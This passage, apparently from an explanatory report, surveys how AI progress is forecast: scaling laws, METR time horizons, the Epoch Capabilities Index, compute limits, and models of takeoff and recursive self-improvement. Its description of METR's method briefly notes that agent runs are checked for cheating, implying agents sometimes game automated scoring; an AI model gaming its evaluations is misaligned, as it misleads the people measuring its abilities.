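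A better scoring rule doesn't always help. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the choice of rule can make emergence look better or worse, but that task performance is still difficult to extrapolate with carefully chosen rules. Partial credit may also be useless to an employer. If a payroll program must be completely correct, the employer cares about the sudden jump in the right-hand column.

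### How many tasks follow a trend?

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined an earlier study of 46 common language tests. They checked whether a simple transformation of the loss put the models' scores on each test close to a straight line, which a forecaster could extend to larger models. It did for 18 of the 46 tests, or 39 percent. On the other 28 tests, the scores fell as models improved, changed direction, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to use.

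They also compared ten of these tests with results from a second research group. On a set of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in the first group's results but followed a clean trend in the second's. The groups' setups differed slightly, including in the number of answer choices. On a set of yes-or-no questions, a trend appeared among the first group's models but not among the second's, because the second group's losses covered too narrow a range.

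That last case is mildly encouraging, since some of the irregular tests might look regular with more data. The 39 percent also comes from only one set of models and tests, and Lourie and colleagues expect better techniques to improve on it. But a forecaster who picks a new test today shouldn't assume it will follow a trend.

Loss predicts a model's abilities fairly well under narrower conditions. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have about the same abilities, even if they differ in size and design. This no longer holds when the training data differs. Lourie and colleagues found that one training collection could look better or worse than another depending on whether they measured loss on web pages or on computer code.

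This limits what anyone can infer from the Chinchilla formula about a model with unlimited parameters and data. Nobody has tested a model whose loss reaches the formula's original floor of 1.69. If some ability appears only below a loss of 1.75, for example, results from Chinchilla and smaller models would not reveal it, and a forecaster could predict the loss exactly without knowing what the model could do.

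### Measuring ability in hours

Instead of predicting one test at a time, forecasters can look for a broad measure of ability that rises steadily. The best known comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how its researchers measure it:

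1. Skilled professionals attempt each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The average time of those who succeed (a geometric mean) becomes the task's length.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and the researchers score the results automatically, then check for cheating.
3. The researchers fit an S-shaped curve that gives the agent's chance of success for each task length.
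4. The length at which this curve crosses 50 percent is the time horizon.

Suppose an agent has even odds of completing a two-hour task, and its odds halve whenever the task gets twice as long. Its odds are then 4 to 1 (80 percent) on a half-hour task and 1 to 4 (20 percent) on an eight-hour task. Its horizon is therefore two hours at 50 percent success and half an hour at 80 percent.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the task takes a person, and agents usually finish much faster. The human testers were new to each task, like a contractor on the first day, and the tasks had clear instructions and a definite right result, so an agent with this horizon can't necessarily do any two hours of office work. The agent also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of the tasks near that length,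 always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew by a factor of 3.3 a year. Most later models have been above that trend. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By November 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) put it at 3.6 months, or a factor of ten a year, and reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person a working week.

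People who followed the trend closely still erred in both directions. ryan_greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments that the horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 was at little more than two hours that month. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed in January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, and gave only a 20 percent chance to more than about 40 hours, roughly a working week. Cotra (2026) was already calling this guess too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* in March, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, though METR had changed its tasks by then.

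### Where the time horizon stops working

To place a model on the scale, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. Understanding AI explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few were left that could show the limit of its ability. METR's estimate for the model was 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

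Long tasks are also expensive to measure. Of the 31 long tasks in the January 2026 collection that METR (2026) describes, only five had lengths based on people doing them, and the rest had estimated lengths. Choices in the analysis also began to matter more as the collection became too easy. METR (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake shortened the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and those of older models by less.

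METR's time horizon trend is more robust than the individual measurements. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data while allowing for errors in the human times. The horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles and the rate of growth stays the same. The trend would be wrong only if the errors differed between short and long tasks, for example because METR hired better people for the harder ones. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test that.

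Equal proportional increases in time horizon may also not reflect equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how much harder longer tasks are for AI. Difficulty hardly rose as task length increased from about 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The doubling time may therefore stay steady even when the rate at which AI systems improve changes.

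METR has since extended its collection of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers the update, whose new tasks are much longer and more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some of the tasks require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. So the trend in hours mainly describes work that somebody can check, which is where AI systems can most easily learn from experience.

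A more hostile critique, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), compared horizons with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 percent success, the horizons Naam estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap was likely because real work is messier than METR's tasks, but this one is very large.

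Part of the gap may come from requests that nobody could fulfil, an objection Naam considers. Suppose 15 percent of real requests are impossible. To succeed at 80 percent of all requests, an agent must then succeed at 94 percent of the possible ones, which means odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. If its odds of success halve each time task length doubles, this alone makes its 80 percent horizon four times shorter. That would still leave a factor of about eight to explain. The horizon is evidently a better guide to how fast AI is progressing on well-defined tasks than to how much of somebody's job an AI system can take over.

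### What an infinite time horizon would mean

The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that an infinite time horizon, which a trend that doubles ever faster may seem to be approaching, would mean something much more modest than unlimited intelligence. He compares it to mean time between failures in engineering, which becomes infinite when a machine stops failing.

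For example, imagine an agent with a fixed chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work:

| Chance of a fatal mistake per hour | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 hours |
| 1% | 69 hours |
| 0.1% | 693 hours |
| 0% | infinite |

Between the second row and the last, the horizon rises from less than two working weeks to infinity, while reliability rises only from 99 to 100 percent. A forecast of an infinite horizon is therefore less absurd than it sounds. It is also less impressive, because the agent in the last row, which never fails at the kinds of task in METR's collection, might still be poor at learning from few examples or at having original ideas, and another system might do the same tasks with far less compute.

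### Combining many tests into one score

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Its designers used a method from school testing. They assumed that every model has one ability, that every benchmark has a difficulty and a steepness, and that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−steepness × (ability − difficulty)))

A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Researchers can still compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link those tests. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set them by giving GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150.

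A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. If the benchmark's steepness means that each extra ten points of ability triple the odds of a right answer, the expected score rises to 75, 90, 96 and then 99 percent. The first ten points add 25 percentage points to the score but the last ten barely change it, so Epoch AI must keep adding harder benchmarks. A model that got every question right on all of them would have infinite ability by this formula, which again illustrates Ord's point.

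In late 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score had been rising by about 15 points a year since spring 2024, roughly twice as fast as before. The acceleration has continued. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in autumn 2026, above the trend for reasoning models that preceded GPT-6 Astra.

METR had access to Anthropic's internal version of the index for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Cotra (2026) summarises the result in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*: the company's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. Mowshowitz (2026) gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders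 can't check how the twofold estimate was reached. If it is right, someone who extended Anthropic's trend from October 2025 would have predicted only about half of the next year's progress.

Even a perfectly measured index would not settle whether progress is explosive. Ord gives the example of chess ratings, where 400 extra points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. If a program gains 100 points a year, its rating rises linearly but its odds rise exponentially. The Epoch index resembles the rating and the time horizon resembles the odds, so a straight line on the index and a time horizon that keeps doubling may describe the same progress.

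Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the index in their calculations but say that both it and the time horizon have flaws. They also warn that AI systems could improve at a narrow set of skills, such as those measured by AI research benchmarks, without improving much at the wider range of tasks that people pay for.

### If the supply of compute slows down

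Both measures are trends over time, and a trend over time gives no direct answer about a world with more or less compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to provide one. They made three main assumptions:

- A model's time horizon depends only on its effective compute.
- Better algorithms come from experiments, and the compute available for experiments sets the pace. Extra research labour, human or artificial, makes no difference.
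- Compute for training and compute for experiments grow together.

From 2019 to 2025, compute and the time horizon both grew at steady exponential rates. Given the assumptions, this implies that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so if one halves, the other does too. With less compute, developers have less for the training run and also discover fewer improvements to the algorithms, and both effects slow progress.

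Under OpenAI's own spending plans, growth in compute slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, the projected date for a one-month time horizon at 50 percent reliability is 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80 percent reliability, the projected date is seven years later than on the old trend.

If the horizon starts growing more slowly, harder milestones are delayed longer because they require more doublings at the slower rate. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months until 2028 and every 14 months after that. Each doubling after 2028 then adds seven months of delay, so a milestone two doublings beyond the 2028 level arrives 14 months late, and one ten doublings beyond it arrives almost six years late.

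The assumption about labour makes little difference here. When Whitfill and colleagues assumed that human researchers help improve algorithms, halving the growth of compute reduced the growth of the horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50.

### If compute grew faster than ever

By the same relation, if compute grew 25-fold a year instead of fivefold, the horizon would double every three and a half months instead of every seven, because the logarithm of compute would grow twice as fast. The relation also implies that infinite compute would make the horizon infinite.

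Whitfill and colleagues estimated that the elasticity of the time horizon to training compute is 0.454, meaning that the horizon rises by 0.454 percent when compute rises by 1 percent. If algorithms didn't improve, ten times the compute would therefore make the horizon 2.8 times as long, and a developer would need about 19 million times as much compute to lengthen it by a factor of 2,000, from a working week to a forty-year career.

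That elasticity comes from 30 data points on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms were the same and only the compute varied. Compute ranged over about four orders of magnitude across the two families. A nineteen-million-fold increase would go a further seven orders of magnitude beyond these models, which were well short of a one-week horizon.

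The points also levelled off slightly at the top, so Whitfill and colleagues fitted a second curve, in which each doubling of compute helps a little less than the last. It fitted the data somewhat better, explaining 97 percent of the relevant variation instead of 95, and it lengthened the delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven. As compute grows without limit, the horizon also grows without limit on the first curve, but it approaches a ceiling on the second because the gains shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Both curves fit the thirty points well, so a forecaster can't tell from the data which is true.

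The historical data don't help much in isolating the effect of compute either. Compute and models' abilities have both grown steadily for six years, but almost anything else that grew steadily over that period could also have caused the gains in ability. OpenAI's staff, for instance, has been growing 1.6-fold a year. To separate the effects, researchers would need a period in which the growth of compute changed pace and the growth of the other inputs did not.

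Since then the horizon's doubling time has fallen from seven months to 3.6. By the proportional rule, that would require compute to grow about 23-fold a year instead of fivefold, but the chip figures that Bogaart and colleagues report show no such jump. Something other than the quantity of compute must have sped up progress. Developers may have become better at training models on tasks with checkable answers, or AI systems may have begun to do a useful share of the research, a possibility that Whitfill and colleagues had ruled out by assumption.

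## How have researchers modelled AI takeoff?

A model of takeoff has to include AI systems that do useful research, which Whitfill and colleagues left out. In 1965, Good was certain that such systems would cause an intelligence explosion, but he had no equation for it. Later researchers wrote several equations and found that the outcome depends on a few quantities that are hard to measure.

### Solomonoff's two equations

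Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, asked how long it would take to get from one machine with roughly human problem-solving ability to machines with many times the capacity of all computer scientists. His model has two equations:

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = k × c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and R is yearly spending on artificial scientists. Both c and x start at 1. In the first equation, spending adds scientists, and adds more of them when computing is cheaper. In the second, a larger community makes the price of computing fall faster. Solomonoff set k so that human scientists alone would halve that price every four years. Once the machine part of the community is as large as the human part, c is 2 and the price halves every two years.

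If yearly spending would buy a tenth of the human community's capacity at the starting price, the equations give a community with infinite capacity after about 11 years. With ten times the spending it takes about 4.5 years, and with a tenth of the spending about 21.5. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, but he thought a hundredfold increase in capacity within those 11 years very likely.

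The feedback loop in his model depends entirely on the price of computing. He also assumed that twice as many scientists make progress twice as fast, and that progress gets no harder as computers improve. Later models differ mainly on those two assumptions.

### Sudden or gradual?

In 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about how sudden a takeoff would be, in blog posts later collected in a book. Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI system would either run out of improvements quickly or improve explosively, because anything in between would require returns that diminish at just the right rate. He also thought one small project might overtake the rest of the world, perhaps within weeks.

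Hanson thought a single project was unlikely to get that far ahead. He argued that most progress comes from many small innovations, which firms copy or buy from one another. He still expected growth to speed up enormously, but across the whole world economy, which might double within weeks. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, his position now looks less relevant because he expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains, and machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading.

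Christiano became the main defender of a gradual takeoff. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that it is easier to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build slightly worse AI first. An AI system that could do 90 percent of research would already transform the economy, so the last 10 percent would arrive in a world already changing fast. A "slow" takeoff therefore brings large changes sooner than a fast one. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he wrote that the two sides disagree mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful AGI.

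Yudkowsky's main counterexample was human evolution. Chimpanzee brains are fairly similar to human ones, but chimpanzees built no civilisation at all. Christiano replied that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for the ability to develop technology, whereas AI developers try to make every model as useful as they can. His reply seems right about commercial products, since a nearly good enough coding agent is already valuable. It is weaker for an ability that is useless until it is complete, such as finishing the ten-step tasks with no partial credit.

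His use of economic output to define a slow takeoff has also drawn criticism. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that people overrate output as a measure of AI progress. An AI system could become very powerful inside a laboratory well before it shows up in national accounts.

### Davidson's compute-centred model

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, from 2023, turned Christiano's kind of gradual takeoff into a model of the whole economy. Davidson measured takeoff from the point where AI could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to the point where it could do all of them. The model works roughly as follows:

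1. The user guesses how much effective compute each of the two points requires. Davidson's best guess was that the second requires about 10,000 times as much as the first.
2. Effective compute grows because companies spend more, chips improve and algorithms improve.
3. As it grows, AI systems do more of the work, including research on chips and algorithms, and investors put in more money. Both speed up the growth in step 2.

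If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would take four years to grow 10,000-fold. If growth rose to a hundredfold a year after two years, it would take three. Davidson's median was also about three years, though with a wide range on both sides.

In this model, a takeoff lasts as long as developers take to accumulate effective compute. If compute were unlimited, they would reach the start and end of takeoff at the same time, and a forecaster would then have to model the research itself.

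### The research equation

Most recent models of AI research use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth in efficiency = k × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of the algorithms, as in effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues note that the compute needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 model, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. "Growth" means the amount added to A each year. k covers everything the other terms leave out.

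L is research labour, and λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, because they duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. Solomonoff suspected that λ would be above 1 for a large machine, since its parts could share all their information.

β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed team improves efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, the team's yearly percentage halves each time efficiency quadruples. In most industries β is well above 0. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that keeping up the usual progress in computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

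Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. Replacing L with A gives

growth in efficiency = k × A^λ × A^(1−β) = k × A^r, where r = 1 + λ − β

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If the first takes three months:

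| r | Eleventh doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 5 years |
| 1.0 | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 3 weeks | 17 months |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1, which happens when λ is greater than β, and fades if r is below 1. Machines' ability to design better machines therefore doesn't guarantee Good's intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky was right that r is unlikely to be exactly 1. But if it is close to 1, progress may look steady for a long time. At r = 1.05, each doubling takes only about 3 percent less time than the last.

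### Software, chip design and chip production

This loop involves only software, but AI systems could also help to build better AI systems by improving the hardware. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops:

- Software: AI systems find better algorithms, data and training methods, which developers can use on the chips they already own.
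- Chip design: AI systems design better chips, but manufacturers have to produce them before anyone benefits.
- Chip production: AI systems and robots build more chip factories and power stations, which takes longest.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better software on existing chips might be enough for an intelligence explosion. This addresses sceptics' frequent objection that AI systems could not improve chips fast enough to cause one.

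Abundant energy would mostly help the production loop, because new chips need power. It would also make efficient chip designs less valuable, since saving electricity would no longer matter. Abundant compute would give the software loop more AI researchers and experiments, but the two hardware loops would then add little, except where a faster chip can speed up a long chain of steps. If both energy and compute were abundant, takeoff would therefore depend almost entirely on software.

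In the real world, hardware also improves through a slower economic loop, in which better AI earns money that pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could sustain acceleration even if the software loop alone could not. But the economic loop depends on construction, and they cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

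### How large a software explosion might be

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated the software loop with compute held constant. The simulation starts when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labour by 900, but they estimated that software progress would be only about 8 times as fast (range 2 to 32), because AI researchers get in each other's way and have to share the compute for experiments.

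Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how many times software doubles when total research effort doubles. This figure is not the exponent r, but both pass 1 at the same point. Davidson and Houlden started from data on computer vision and adjusted the estimate step by step:

| Consideration | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Past research on computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also yields more capable models | 2.8 |
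| Developers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger computers to design for | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software improves | 1.2 |

Their final range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, so it includes both rapid fading and rapid acceleration. Several of the adjustments are larger than the difference between the final estimate, about 1.2, and 1. The fourth and fifth rows apply only because the researchers held compute constant. Without those two rows, the same method gives about 2.8, so a growing supply of compute would make acceleration much more likely.

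Davidson and Houlden also assumed that software has a limit. They used an estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes roughly 10^24 operations. If the first AI systems able to replace researchers take 10^28 operations to train, software could become 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. People also learn from limited and poorly chosen data, so they set the limit higher, between a million and 10^16 times the starting efficiency. They describe this limit as the most uncertain part of the model.

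In about 60 percent of their simulations, at least three years of AI progress at the recent rate happened within one year, and in about 20 percent, at least ten years of progress did. The initial jump in speed explains much of this. Software accounts for about half of recent progress, so software research at eight times the usual speed produces four years' worth of overall progress in a year, even if the research never speeds up further. With their other median settings, an estimate of 1.2 corresponds to an r of only about 1.05.

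*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay by a neuroscientist, argues that a single constraint can stop exponential growth and expects AI to level off around the best human ability. The first point is sound, and Davidson and Houlden's limit reflects it. But it doesn't determine where growth levels off, and nothing about human brains suggests they are the limit. A takeoff could end after a thousandfold improvement and still be very large.

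### Whether researchers can replace compute

The most disputed assumption in these models is that AI researchers can make progress without more compute for experiments. If every new idea needs a large test, a million AI researchers with no additional chips will spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. They need less compute for each discovery if they can use smaller tests or choose their experiments better.

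In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily compute can replace researchers, using the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies can easily replace researchers with compute, they should respond by using much more compute per researcher. The elasticity of substitution measures this response. A value of 2 means that when compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labour, companies use 2 percent more of it per researcher. If the value is above 1, each input can largely replace the other, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input limits how much research gets done.

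Their first model, which counts raw compute, gave 2.58. An explosion is then possible if λ is greater than β, as in the equation above. Their second model counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest AI models. Those AI models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher, although compute became cheaper. This second model gave −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments, and an explosion would require a negative β, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. In that case even a fixed team of human researchers would eventually cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

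The data can't show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and nobody outside the companies knew how much compute went to research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the compute used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, nine times as much as final training runs. If the true ratio was constant, assuming the wrong value would not affect the results, but a ratio that changed over the years would, especially in the second model.

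The two sides also disagree about whether better algorithms relieve the shortage. Forethought's researchers point out that more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a company could run more experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu note that the same algorithms also make the largest models more powerful. If experiments have to scale up with those models to be informative, the company can run no more of them than before.

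Unlimited compute would remove this objection, because AI researchers could run every experiment they thought of. A large but finite increase might not, because developers may also train larger models. If a developer gets a hundred times the compute and trains models a hundred times as large, it can still run only as many full-size experiments as before.

Unlimited compute would also let developers benefit from methods that help only at a large scale. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, ability equals training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, but efficiency above the level of compute adds nothing. With 100 units of compute, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 raises ability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising efficiency further, to 1,000, adds nothing unless compute also grows.

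The other obstacles would remain. Good ideas would still get harder to find, AI researchers would still duplicate some of each other's work, and software would still have limits. An experiment that takes three months would still take three months, no matter how many others ran at the same time. Unlimited compute makes r matter more because it removes the constraint that might have stopped an explosion even with r above 1.

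### The 15 percent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by asking how much more productive research becomes when AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it continues without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs, and calculate that this requires research productivity to rise by about 15 percent per point.

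A 1 percent improvement in algorithms raises effective compute by 1 percent, which adds about 0.065 points to the index, based on its past relation to compute. If each point makes research 15 percent more productive, that adds about 1 percent to research effort. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that 1 percent more effort yields 1 percent more efficiency. The first improvement therefore leads to another of about the same size. If each point makes research more than 15 percent more productive, each improvement is larger than the last.

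Cunningham and colleagues compared this threshold with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI for software engineers. By 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, which is about 9 percent per point, compounded over 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have taken more than a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would be only about 4 percent per point. But they also think the gain per point is rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

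The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold, as in Epoch AI's guess, and research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, so 9 percent would be enough to sustain the loop. At the lower end of Epoch AI's range, twofold a year, the threshold would be about 24 percent. The calculation therefore doesn't rule out that the loop was already sustaining itself.

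An acceleration could also be temporary. If training has two equally expensive steps and AI systems can improve only one, even making that step free would only halve the total cost. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI systems are better at some parts of research than others. The acceleration might also stay confined to AI research and other easily checked work if the abilities that most of the economy needs depend on data that is hard to collect.

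### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project models takeoff as a series of milestones. Its AI Futures Model has three stages:

1. AI systems automate coding. The stage ends when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
2. AI systems acquire research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions. Better taste lets a company learn more from the same compute.
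3. AI systems do essentially all AI research, and each generation helps to build the next. They go from automating research to matching top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, and then far beyond.

The group used to estimate when the first stage would end from METR's time horizon, but nobody could agree on how long a horizon full automation required. In 2026 it began to rely more on how much AI speeds up software engineers. A simplified version of this method subtracts 1 from the speed-up and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. One of the group's forecasters estimated that AI made engineers twice as fast in mid-2026, that the remainder doubled every five months, and that full automation would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The remainder must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

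The result depends heavily on the starting speed-up. If AI made engineers only 1.2 times as fast, the remainder after subtracting 1 would have to rise from 0.2 to 19, and the same calculation gives about 33 months. A METR study had found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

The full model also accounts for limits on compute for experiments and the difficulty of finding new ideas. In 2026 the group added a delay for training, because a new AI system has to be trained before anyone can benefit from better algorithms, and this made very fast takeoffs less likely in its results. The model doesn't cover AI-designed chips or AI-built factories, so two of its three forecasters adjust their forecasts by hand to allow for them. All three assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows, with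 no government or developer slowing things down.

### Evidence from the laboratories

AI companies now measure some of these quantities themselves. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that, according to a securities filing, Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

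Anthropic's research as a whole may have sped up by much less than 45 times. If coding takes up half of a project and becomes 45 times faster, the whole project becomes only about twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. METR assessed that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026, which is consistent with a speed-up of that size, though more compute could also explain part of the gain.

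Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported in October that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that the company's internal index of AI ability had kept rising at a steady rate. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A month later the company's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless self-improvement sped up very recently or Kavukcuoglu meant something broader than a faster rise in the index.

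*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested research taste directly by giving Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. The participants designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt at each problem, and that efficiency had been doubling about every three months.

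TasteVal is relevant to the dispute about compute bottlenecks because an AI researcher that learns as much from 10 experiments as the best person learns from 23 can partly make up for a shortage of chips. This favours Whitfill and Wu's first model, although its eight problems can't show whether good judgement also replaces the largest and most expensive experiments. OpenAI also seems to value the extra labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite its report that the share of its research compute used to run coding models grew a hundredfold in six months.

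The evidence shows that AI is speeding up AI research, probably by a good deal at Anthropic. It is weaker on whether the feedback loop could sustain itself, because the companies' spending on compute was growing at the same time. Sarma and colleagues call AI's effect on AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability, and recommend that laboratories measure it in a standard way. Anthropic currently counts code and Google DeepMind counts changes that need human help, so outsiders can't easily compare the two companies.

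### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, object to treating any of these loops as a forecast of what will happen to the world. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades. In their view, researchers must first invent methods, then companies must turn them into useful products, and then people and organisations must change how they work. Faster invention doesn't make people and organisations change equally fast.

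One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and produced many false alarms. Mistakes like this are harmful, so hospitals, banks and regulators have good reason to adopt new systems slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that more intelligence always brings more power. They predicted that AI would not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections, because the unpredictability of events limits how accurate those forecasts can be.

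As late as 2026, economic data gave some support to the objection that slow adoption would limit AI's effects. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 percent over the next three. The objection would still apply if resources were unlimited, because more compute would not by itself make a hospital change its procedures.

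The argument that adoption is slow applies less well to AI research. An AI company can start using a new model internally on the day it finishes training, because it needs no regulator's approval and its staff are eager to try the model. Takeoff could therefore go a long way inside a few companies before hospitals saw its effects. Slow adoption also protects existing organisations only while customers have no alternative. If AI systems could run a whole accounting firm, for example, customers could switch to it without waiting for the old firms to reorganise, though the new firm might still need a licence.

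## Is there a point at which takeoff models stop predicting?

In Solomonoff's equations, the scientific community's capacity becomes infinite after about 11 years. The research equation also reaches infinity at a finite date if r stays above 1. Mathematicians call such a date a singularity. Ord is not sure that anyone who works on these models believes the infinity will happen. Modellers usually expect the equation to stop matching the world before the singularity, but they can't tell from the equation when.

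### How an equation reaches infinity

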